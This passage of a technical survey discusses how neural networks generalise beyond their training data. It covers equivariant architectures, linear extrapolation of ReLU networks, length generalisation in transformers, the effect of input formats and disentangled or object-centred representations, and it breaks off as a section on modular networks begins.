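AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, dropped AlphaFold 2's equivariant architecture. Some evidence supports this choice. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that unconstrained networks can match or beat equivariant ones at simulating atoms, though perhaps only after longer training. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) cites tasks on which removing the equivariance constraint made training more stable and improved the results, even though the tasks had the symmetry.

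Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces, and fitted the loss to a power law in the amount of computation C:

loss = F · C^(−γ)

A larger γ means a greater benefit from each increase in computation.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in loss from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none built in | 0.142 | 28% |
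| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 60% |

If the exponents hold, the advantage of the equivariant networks grows with scale. The networks kept this advantage when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours of processor time, even though equivariant operations run less efficiently. Penalising an unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry left γ unchanged.

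But the networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms at a time. Every model also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and transformers trained unstably on this task, so the unconstrained network used a different architecture. On a different task, Brehmer and colleagues had found that unconstrained networks with augmentation could match equivariant ones, given enough computation.

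Evidence is also mixed on whether equivariance helps more when data are scarce. In a study of fluid flow, *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) found equivariance most useful for small networks with little data. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites findings that augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce, while built-in equivariance improves faster as data accumulate. It calls for more systematic comparisons, which seem necessary. For now, the case for exact symmetry is clearest when the test data include orientations that training could not cover. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test this case because they measured loss on held-out molecules from the same dataset.

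### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Most architectures have consequences outside the training range that nobody designed. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit bends the graph once, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. Beyond the last bend, each unit adds either zero or a straight line, so the whole function is a straight line.

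Suppose the network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1, fits them closely, and has all its bends within that range. Its slope at x = 1 is about 2, so for larger inputs

f(x) ≈ 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1.

The error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)². At x = 3 the network returns 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it returns 19 instead of 100. More examples between −1 and 1 improve the fit there but do not reduce the error at 3.

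The architecture allows a network to have bends beyond the training data, and with enough of them it could follow x² as far as 10. So the argument also needs a claim about training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved one for an idealised network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. Along any ray from the origin, the trained network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin.

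In experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and a straight line fitted those predictions with an R² above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

They extrapolated linear functions well when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs took only negative values. Xu and colleagues relate this to spurious correlations. If the training data show camels only in deserts, they contain no examples in the direction that corresponds to camels elsewhere.

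The choice of activation function affects how a network extrapolates beyond the training data. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A designer who knows the general form of the answer can therefore choose a suitable activation function. The wave-like activation function that Teney and colleagues learned for arithmetic with remainders also suits its task.

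### Networks that match an algorithm

Xu and colleagues used the straight-line result to explain why some networks do extrapolate on complicated tasks. A graph network works on a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. It stores some numbers h(u) for each node u and repeatedly updates them from the node's neighbours:

h(u) ← sum over neighbours v of N( h(v), h(u), length of the edge from v to u ),

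where N is a small ReLU network that every node shares.

Now consider finding the shortest route from a starting town to every other town. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats a similar step:

d(u) ← minimum over neighbours v of [ d(v) + length of the edge from v to u ].

If a town has neighbours 3 km and 5 km from the start, and the roads from them are 4 km and 1 km long, its distance from the start is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1, or 6 km. If the designer replaces the sum in the graph network with a minimum, N only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it to roads a hundred times longer than those in the training data. Since every town uses the same N, the graph network can also handle larger maps. With the sum, N would have to learn a non-linear function whose outputs add up to the minimum, and it would not extrapolate.

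The experiments were consistent with this explanation. Networks that took a minimum had much smaller errors than networks that summed on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths. The difference was smaller on graphs like those in training, so ordinary held-out data would have been a poor guide for choosing between them.

The training data still mattered. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbours that any node had, networks that took a maximum did worse after training only on rings. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, so rings give little evidence of how to handle nodes with more or fewer.

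Nerem and colleagues showed that trained graph networks can learn a version of Bellman-Ford that works for shortest paths of any length (cited in Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*).

In all these cases, someone already knew which algorithm solved the problem. The designer can also supply part of the answer in the inputs. Networks that predict how bodies move under gravity extrapolated better when Xu and colleagues gave them a pre-computed term for the pull between each pair of bodies.

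### Counting programs and longer inputs

Designers of language models have no such algorithm to copy, and they use the transformer for almost everything. Its central operation is attention. For each position in a text, the model scores that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. This works for any number of positions, so a transformer trained on strings of 30 tokens will accept strings of 300. It may not handle the longer strings correctly, and this is known as the problem of length generalisation.

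One attempt to predict how transformers handle inputs unlike their training data uses C-RASP, a small programming language. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes C-RASP as a model of what transformers can do. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. An attention head with equal weights can do the same job, because it returns the share of positions that meet the condition.

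Checking whether brackets are balanced is a good example. A string such as (())() is balanced if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. A program can count both kinds at each position, then check that the number of positions where closing brackets are ahead is zero and that the final counts are equal. The same short program works for strings of six brackets or six thousand.

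Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a language related to C-RASP. Huang and colleagues proved part of this in 2025. They considered an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to some length. For tasks with a C-RASP program, this learner is eventually correct on inputs of every length, but the proof does not establish how long the training inputs must be.

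### How long must the training strings be?

Izzo and colleagues gave the first numerical bounds for transformers. Let f be the correct function and g the function the learner has found, both computed by idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length. Suppose f and g agree on every string of up to N tokens. The aim is to find an N large enough to ensure that they also nearly agree on every longer string.

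The proof replaces each long string x with a short string z on which both transformers behave in nearly the same way. Then

f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x).

For a transformer that averages over all positions, z only needs to contain each token in about the same proportion as x. For example, a million tokens that are 60 per cent 0s and 40 per cent 1s have the same average as ten tokens with six 0s and four 1s. Finding one z that works for both f and g is difficult because they may attend to different positions.

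For one-layer transformers with rounded arithmetic, the required length is at most of the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ)  and  L² Δ⁷ S⁶ τ² / ε².

Here ε is the permitted error, S is the number of different tokens, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the positional information repeats, and τ is how far back the network can track exact distances. Doubling S multiplies the second term by 64, and doubling Δ multiplies it by 128.

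The first term comes from rounding. In this model, a position whose score is γ below the best gets a weight of n^(−γ) relative to the best, where n is the length of the string. With p bits of precision, that weight rounds to zero once n reaches 2^(p/γ). After that, attention is a plain average over the best-scoring positions. If p = 16 and the smallest gap between scores is 1, this happens at 65,536 tokens, but if the gap is one half, it happens at about 4.3 billion. Izzo and colleagues note that attention can settle into this pattern much sooner, and it did in their experiments.

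In the experiments, one-layer transformers learned tasks such as averaging every p-th token. As the test strings grew longer, the error levelled off. The final level was lower after training on longer strings and higher for larger values of p, as the theory suggests, but the experiments do not test the exact exponents.

The bound assumes agreement on every short string, whereas real training uses a sample. Izzo and colleagues also prove a version for average error, but it assumes that short and long strings have similar statistics. If some tokens appear only in long strings, training on short strings cannot be enough.

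*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program with two or more layers. For a more limited form of C-RASP, equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, the paper gives a formula, but the length it returns grows exponentially. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) therefore studies fixed-precision transformers and treats full C-RASP as too broad for useful bounds.

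### Positions and digits

Attention ignores the order of its inputs unless something supplies it. The causal mask supplies some of this information by letting each position see only earlier ones. Most designers also add a positional encoding. RoPE, the standard choice in large language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. ALiBi instead lowers the attention scores of distant positions.

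A test string longer than those in training gives a network both unfamiliar positions and a larger problem. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping every string at 256 tokens. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 positions, then tested them on other delays as well. All the networks were accurate on the familiar delays. On new delays in this copying task, the network with no positional encoding did best, and the one with RoPE, the most widely used encoding, did worst.

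The order in which a network writes digits can also make a task easier to extend. In binary, 01111 + 00001 = 10000, but 01111 + 00000 = 01111. The first digit of the sum depends on the last digits of the two numbers because a carry may pass through every position. A network that writes the sum from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

When a network writes a binary sum from right to left, each digit depends only on the current pair of digits and the carry. The network can recover the carry from the previous column. If the two digits there were equal, the carry equals them, and if they differed, it is the opposite of the sum digit just written. Each new digit therefore depends on five bits, however long the numbers are.

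The network still has to find the right column, which depends on the positional encoding. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the earlier successes of McLeish, Cho and their colleagues with addition to improved encodings. Altabaa and colleagues tried four formats, in which the digits of the two numbers were in separate blocks or alternated, and the sum was written in either direction. In the format they used for their main results, with separate blocks and the sum written from left to right, small transformers learned to add only short numbers. Accuracy on longer numbers was still rising with more data and varied widely between random seeds, which suggests that training had trouble finding a solution the network could represent.

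### Seven theories compared with experiment

Altabaa and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which theories of transformers predict what these models learn. They applied seven theories to 19 kinds of task, including finding the majority in a string of bits, looking up a numbered item, matching brackets and deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected. They used each theory to classify the tasks it covered as easy or hard, and where nobody had worked out the answer, they proved it themselves.

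In the first experiment, they trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on inputs of the same size as those in training. In the second, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on inputs up to size 256, using three network sizes and nine ways of handling position, including RoPE, ALiBi and no encoding. They also tested five language models, released between July 2024 and March 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

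| Theory | Picture of a transformer | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each attention head selects one position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | the same, with gates that can also count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | a program that counts earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
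| MPC | many computers that exchange short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | a narrow channel from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | training fails if single bits often change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

C-RASP made the most correct predictions of any theory in every experiment. Its record on longer inputs is respectable, since predicting that every task is hard would have been right on 10 of the 16 tasks. For the language models, the same prediction would have been right on 15 of 17, more than any theory did, including C-RASP.

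Across all seven theories, predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease.

| Experiment | "Hard" and correct | "Easy" and correct | Tasks that proved hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
| Longer inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
| Language models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

Part of the difference arises because most tasks were hard, but the two kinds of prediction also rest on different evidence. Researchers often show that a task is easy by setting a network's weights by hand, and training may never find those weights. Chang and Bisk (2025) point out more generally in *Model Successor Functions* that a solution may exist but be out of the optimiser's reach or contrary to the learner's bias. Predictions of ease based on TC⁰ have even less support, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what transformers can do.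 MPC and BAPO allow unlimited computation at each position, which no real network has.

A theory can be right that a task is hard for transformers but wrong about why. According to several theories, transformers cannot compute parity, whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The trained transformers did fail, even on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. A network of that size could represent a table of 256 answers, so the obstacle was training. The sensitivity theory fits this case best, because flipping any single bit changes the parity.

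Another failure of training was that small transformers could not learn to check whether a graph contains a particular edge from the final answer alone. They mostly succeeded when the researchers put the question before the list of edges and also gave the correct response for each edge. One configuration then generalised to size 256.

Other errors come from what a theory leaves out. Theories in which each attention head selects a single position predict that majority is hard, yet transformers learned it and generalised to longer strings by averaging. C-RASP's only operation is counting, so it predicts that finding the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and returning whatever followed it is hard. Transformers learned this too, and 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding generalised to size 256. Real attention can both average and look things up by content, and none of the more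 successful theories captures both.

Success on longer inputs was often fragile. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 135 networks trained on each version of it reached 90 per cent accuracy (adjusted for guessing) at every size tested. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, C-RASP correctly predicted success, but only one of the 27 combinations achieved it, on one of five random seeds. That network's only positional encoding was a marker at the start of the string. Looking up an item worked with sinusoidal encodings, which add waves of different frequencies to the input. Returning the symbol after an earlier occurrence required encodings of relative distance. No encoding worked for every task, and none of the seven theories explains which one a task needs.

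The language models failed on long inputs at some tasks that the small transformers had learned, including majority and item lookup. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, the largest tested. Addition remained an exception, partly because 3 to 25 per cent of the model's answers, depending on the digit format, ran out of space. The theories describe a single pass through a network, but a model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes and, given enough of them, can in principle carry out any computation.

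## How much depends on the format in which data are represented?

Positional encodings and the order of digits affect whether a transformer can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Both are choices about how to represent data as numbers before training, and the same network may extrapolate well with one representation and badly with another.

### Sine or polynomial?

Near zero, the sine function is almost equal to a polynomial of degree 9, the start of its Taylor series:

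x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) used a sine function and a polynomial to show how much the input format matters. The root-mean-square difference between the two functions is only about 0.0016 between −π and π, but they separate quickly beyond π. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 800 at 3π.

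In one experiment, a network was trained on values of sin x between −π and π and tested between π and 3π. The error percentages are the average error divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always outputs 0 scores 100 per cent. When the network's input was x, its error was 0.3 per cent inside the training interval and 155.9 per cent outside it. When the input was the pair (sin x, cos x), an identical network had an error of 0.3 per cent both inside and outside the interval.

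Using sin x and cos x as inputs would help with any function that repeats every 2π, not only sin x. The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π land on the same point. The test interval is the training interval shifted by 2π, so in the new coordinates the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, and the network doesn't have to extrapolate. A rotation-invariant network has equal error on upright and rotated photographs for the same reason.

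However, these coordinates exclude every function that does not repeat. If the polynomial is the true function, the same network's error outside the training interval is 99.8 per cent, about as bad as always answering 0, because a sine wave is tiny compared with the polynomial. A method that fits sparse polynomials in x, trained on the polynomial's values, had no error outside the interval if the polynomial was the true function, but an error of more than 9,999 per cent if the sine was.

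### What the training interval can reveal

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well anyone can tell two such functions apart from data inside the interval. Suppose that one of two known functions produced the data. Their root-mean-square difference on the training inputs is at most ε, and each of the n observations has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then, for any method of choosing between them, there is at least one of the two functions for which the probability of choosing correctly is no more than

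Φ(t/2),  where t = √n · ε/σ

and Φ(u) is the probability that a normal variable is less than u standard deviations above its mean.

The n observations form a single point in n-dimensional space. Each of the two functions predicts a point, and these points are about √n · ε apart. The best method picks the function whose point is nearer to the data. It makes a mistake when noise moves the data past the midpoint, which is t/2 standard deviations from the true function's point.

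With 100 observations, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the predicted points are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 apart. That makes t equal to 1, so the limit, Φ(0.5), is about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The limit applies to cross-validation and every other score computed on data from the interval. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,080 observations.

More data from the same source does help here, unlike in the red-pixel example, where the two hypotheses agreed exactly on the training distribution. The bound also does not limit the sine experiment, which had no noise. Data from the interval were enough in principle to identify the sine, but learners still went wrong in practice. In 300 trials, cross-validation chose among four sets of inputs for a linear regression: (sin x, cos x), powers of x up to 7, powers up to 9, and x alone. It chose the sine and cosine 244 times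 and one of the sets of powers 56 times.

A few observations from just outside the interval are far more informative. When Aguilar and colleagues scored the four candidates on a narrow strip beyond the boundary, they picked the sine and cosine every time. Suppose the two functions in the numerical example move apart by 0.1 for each unit of x past the boundary. With 100 observations spread across a strip one unit wide, the best method chooses correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time. Collecting such observations is useful where possible, but it replaces part of the extrapolation problem with new data.

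### The same weights, different inputs

The format matters for pretrained models too. Aguilar and colleagues repeated the sine test with TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series, without changing either model's weights. Replacing x with (sin x, cos x) reduced TabPFN's error outside the interval from 226.2 to 0.1 per cent. Adding the sine and cosine to the original series reduced TimesFM's from 8.9 to 1.0 per cent.

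TimesFM's low error without the extra inputs suggests that pretraining had already given it a bias towards repeating patterns. That bias was wrong for the polynomial data, which TimesFM still continued as a wave, with an error of 99.8 per cent.

### Planets and tissue samples

A case from astronomy shows the same effect with real measurements. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period T depends on its average distance a from its star and on the star's mass M. In logarithms, the law is a straight-line relation:

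log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out.

| Inputs | Model | Error, inner planets | Error, outer planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| a and M | linear regression | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| log a only | linear regression | 16.4% | 21.2% |
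| log a and log M | neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a and log M | linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The last model recovered the law almost exactly, with coefficients of 1.493 and −0.493. The network with the same inputs was nearly as accurate on the inner planets but failed on the outer ones. Taking logarithms makes the relation linear, but the outer planets are still outside the training range, so a model has to extend the line beyond that range, which linear regression does by construction and the network failed to do.

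TabPFN had the same difficulty extrapolating x² from the interval between 1 and 2 up to 10. Its error was 80.3 per cent with the original numbers and 85.4 per cent with logarithms, while linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2 per cent. Aguilar and colleagues therefore treat the choice of features and the choice of model as one assumption. For instance, a method that fits sine waves to x would not need the sine and cosine as inputs.

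We have no simple law from which to derive a format for photographs, but knowledge of how the images were made can help. Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset on which Miller and colleagues found a wide range of accuracies at a new hospital, contains images of tissue that each hospital stained differently. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on images from three hospitals and measured the probability that it would score a random tumour image above a random normal one. This probability was over 99 per cent at the training hospitals and 75 per cent at a new one. When they first converted every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the probability at the new hospital rose to 98 per cent.

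The physical model may not explain the improvement. Giving each image's colour channels the same mean and spread, which uses no information about dyes, raised the figure to 99 per cent. Randomly changing the colours during training raised it to 97 per cent. The network mainly needed a way to ignore colour differences between hospitals, which several formats provide.

### Partly correct features

A designer's guess about the right features is often only partly correct. Aguilar and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on artificial functions that repeat every 2π in each of several inputs. With two inputs, the root-mean-square error outside the training range was 0.008 for sines and cosines of the correct frequency, 0.258 when the frequency was 10 per cent too low, and 0.554 for the raw inputs. Inside the training range, however, the wrong frequency gave a slightly lower error than the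 right one (0.004 against 0.008), so ordinary validation would have favoured the wrong format.

Converting only some of the inputs was worse than converting none. With four inputs that jointly affected the output, the error was 0.353 when all four stayed raw, 0.535 when three were converted, and 0.009 when all four were converted.

Even with the exact features, the network needed more than 4ⁿ examples when the output depended on all n inputs together. With four inputs, 4⁴ = 256 examples gave an R² of 0.66 outside the training range, and 5⁴ = 625 gave 0.99. With eight inputs, 4⁸ = 65,536 examples gave only 0.86. A good format removes the need to extrapolate, but the number of input combinations still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

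Instead of guessing the frequency, one can let the network learn it. In a test with two inputs, this gave an error of 0.509, barely better than 0.560 with raw inputs and far from 0.003 with the exact features. Other frequencies fitted the training data equally well, so training did not single out the right one.

### Disentangled representations

Researchers in computer vision hoped that networks could learn a good format from images alone. They wanted a short list of numbers, each tracking one factor of variation, such as an object's size or brightness. They call such a representation disentangled. Definitions vary, but the usual idea is that changing one factor should change only one number. A program that reads size from the number that tracks it should then be unaffected by an unfamiliar combination of size and brightness.

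Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images cannot identify such a representation without further assumptions. The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Define two other quantities:

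u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two hypothetical machines draw hearts. The first has one dial for size and one for brightness. The second has dials for u and v, so turning either of them changes both size and brightness. If someone sets each machine's dials at random from the same normal distribution, the two machines produce the same images with the same frequencies.

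A representation that separates size from brightness is disentangled for the first machine and entangled for the second. Because the two machines produce identical distributions of images, a learner given only images, however many, cannot determine which machine made them, so no method can be right about both.

The theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density, not just normal ones. One way to see this is to convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, mix the results as above, and convert back. A heart at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness is then at the 76th percentile for both u and v.

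This is close to Goodman's point about colour words. People consider size and brightness more basic than u and v, but nothing in the images reflects that preference. Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that the goal is hopeless. Real images may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit, but the bias must match the process that generated the images.

The most common methods use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. A penalty encourages the numbers to be statistically independent. This penalty is not enough, because u and v in the example are as independent as size and brightness.

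The theorem concerns what is possible in general, so Locatello and colleagues also tested what happens in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, and no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

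Some additional information can distinguish the two machines. Suppose the learner receives pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Two hearts that differ only in size differ in both u and v, so such pairs are evidence against the second machine. Methods that use pairs or similar hints are called weakly supervised, and some provably identify the true factors. But the proofs assume unlimited data and apply only to the training distribution.

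### Seventeen methods on four datasets

In 2021, Schott and colleagues tested whether learned representations help with factor values and combinations absent from training. They compared 17 methods and trained more than 2,000 models. Four methods learned disentangled representations, one from single images and three with weak supervision. Ten trained networks with different architectures directly on labelled images. The other three used networks pretrained on ImageNet.

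The images came from four datasets. dSprites contains flat white shapes, Shapes3D contains simple objects in a coloured room, and CelebGlow contains artificial faces that vary in smile, hair colour and age. MPI3D, the most realistic, contains photographs of objects on a robotic arm. Each model had to predict the value of every factor in an image. For the disentanglement methods, a small network learned to predict the factors from the finished representation.

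The researchers divided each dataset in four ways. A random split was the in-distribution baseline. The other three tested new combinations, interpolation and extrapolation, as in the earlier example of hearts and squares. For extrapolation on dSprites, the training images had horizontal positions 0 to 24 and the test set included positions 25 to 31, with similar cut-offs for vertical position, angle and size. An image went into the test set if any of these values was beyond its cut-off, which left only about a third of the images for training. For new combinations, every training image had a position or angle near the low end of its range, and no test image did.

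They scored each factor by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor).

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the factor's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table shows scores for some of the models on MPI3D, averaged over factors.

| Method | Random split | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (disentangled, no labels) | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
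| PCL (disentangled, weak supervision) | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Fully connected network | 0.97 | 0.04 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Rotation-equivariant network (large) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Most models were nearly perfect on the random split, and all of them did much worse on the other three. Architecture and pretraining made a difference, but no method did well throughout. The rotation-equivariant network was among the best on new combinations in MPI3D and among the worst on dSprites.

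The exception was Shapes3D, where an ordinary convolutional network scored 1.00 on new combinations and 0.97 on interpolation, but only 0.49 on extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that this dataset is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it first has to find the object. A computer-generated version of MPI3D gave similar results, so the difficulty did not come from using real photographs.

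### Errors towards the average

When only one factor was outside its training range, the models misjudged that factor but usually still reported the others almost as accurately as on the random split, although the results varied more. For example, if a heart was further to the right than any in training, a model would misjudge its position but not its size. Schott and colleagues call the models "fairly modular" in this sense.

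For the factor outside its range, the models gave answers closer to the training average than the truth was. The researchers measured this by

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|.

If the training positions run from 0 to 24, their average is 12. A model that predicts 21 for a heart at position 30 has r = (21 − 12)/(30 − 12) = 0.5. Nearly all values of r were below 1. On three of the datasets, different models' predictions for these factors were also strongly correlated with one another but negatively correlated with the true values, so the predictions tended to be lower for objects further out.

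This need not conflict with the finding of Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside the training data. Those lines run through the space of inputs, which here are pixel values. Moving a heart to the right darkens some pixels and lights up others, and this does not trace a straight line through that space. A network that continues in a straight line from pixels therefore need not continue the trend in position.

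### True factors and learned ones

Models designed for disentanglement did not solve the problem, and as a group they did worse than networks trained directly on labels. Among the models designed for disentanglement, those with more disentangled representations tended to do better (the correlation was 0.63), but the strength of this relation varied between datasets and splits.

To find the cause of the failure, Schott and colleagues replaced the learned representation with the true factors, in some runs with their signs reversed. The small network that reads the factors then had an R² of at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. The failure therefore arose earlier, when the encoder converted unfamiliar images into numbers.

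The oracle result is weaker evidence for the benefits of a good format than it appears, because the network received the answers as its input and only had to copy them or reverse their signs. The result shows that a representation that stayed correct outside the training range would be enough for this task, but not that it would be enough for a harder one.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used an oracle in a harder test, reported in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). Their models answered questions about scenes of three to six objects, some with combinations of properties absent from training. In CLEVRTex, one of their artificial worlds, an object can have any of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. They kept 20 per cent of the combinations for testing and trained on 80, 40 or 20 per cent.

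A model given the true properties of every object answered almost all test questions correctly after training on 80 per cent of the combinations. After training on 20 per cent, its test accuracy was below 80 per cent, although it was still nearly perfect on familiar combinations. As in the experiments with sines and cosines, the correct format was not enough when training covered too few combinations.

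### Objects instead of factors

Later research has not settled how much disentanglement helps. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence from several studies as "mixed or limited". *GDLAM* (2026) reports a favourable result for a model that learns codes for a robot's actions and divides each code into four groups of numbers. The model had a lower in-distribution error than models with a single undivided code, and its error rose less out of distribution. This is consistent with a benefit from separating factors, but it is evidence from only one system.

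Much recent work separates objects instead of factors. A list of factors suits an image of one heart, but a scene with five objects has five sizes and five colours, and the representation must record which size goes with which colour. An object-centred representation has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each of which ideally describes one object. The usual method, slot attention, resembles clustering. The slots compete for patches of the image, and each slot summarises the patches assigned to it.

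Kapl and colleagues compared slots with the ordinary output of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. DINOv2 represents each image by 256 vectors, one for each patch, and the object-centred version condenses these into seven slots. They trained transformers of two sizes to answer questions from each representation. The table gives percentage accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex.

| Combinations used in training | Small transformer, patches | Small transformer, slots | Large transformer, patches | Large transformer, slots |
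|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots clearly helped the small transformer here. They also helped when training images were scarce, and they needed less computation. Other ways of reducing the 256 patches to seven vectors generally did worse, so the benefit does not come only from having fewer vectors.

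Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalisation. But with the large transformer and the full training set, slots beat patches on the hardest split by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the three artificial worlds. Training on 20 rather than 80 per cent of the combinations lowered the scores of both representations by more than 25 points in CLEVRTex. For a capable model with plenty of data, the choice between slots and patches mattered much less than the range of combinations in training.

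Slots have done worse than patches on real photographs. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots and patches to language models with up to about seven billion weights and tested them on standard questions about images. Patches did better in nearly every comparison, and the difference was largest when the model had to locate an object from a description. With one language model, patches from DINOv2 scored 65.5 on this task, patches from the older DINOv1 scored 46.2, and the best slots scored 43.9.

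Part of the reason seems to be that pretrained networks already represent which patches belong to the same object. Dey and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to the patches identified these groupings more reliably than the slots did. Forming the slots also discarded information. In one method with seven slots, a classifier identified an object's category 49 per cent of the time from its slot and 61 per cent of the time from a plain average of the patches that the slot covered. A difference remained with 144 slots.

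These benchmarks do not hold out particular combinations of properties, so they do not contradict the CLEVRTex results. They show that a format can make some structure easier to use and still lose details that a later task requires.

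## Do modular networks generalise better to new combinations?

Slots divide up the representation of a scene. A modular network also divides up the computation, so that separate parts of the network handle separate parts of a problem. Researchers hope that a network that has learned each part of a problem separately will also handle new combinations of those parts correctly.

### Modular structure and modular behaviour

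Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system as one whose parts have strong connections inside them and weak connections to one another. Typically each part, or module, specialises in one function and can perform it without much help from the others, so a designer can reuse it elsewhere. Many modular networks compute

output = Σ pᵢ(x) · moduleᵢ(x),

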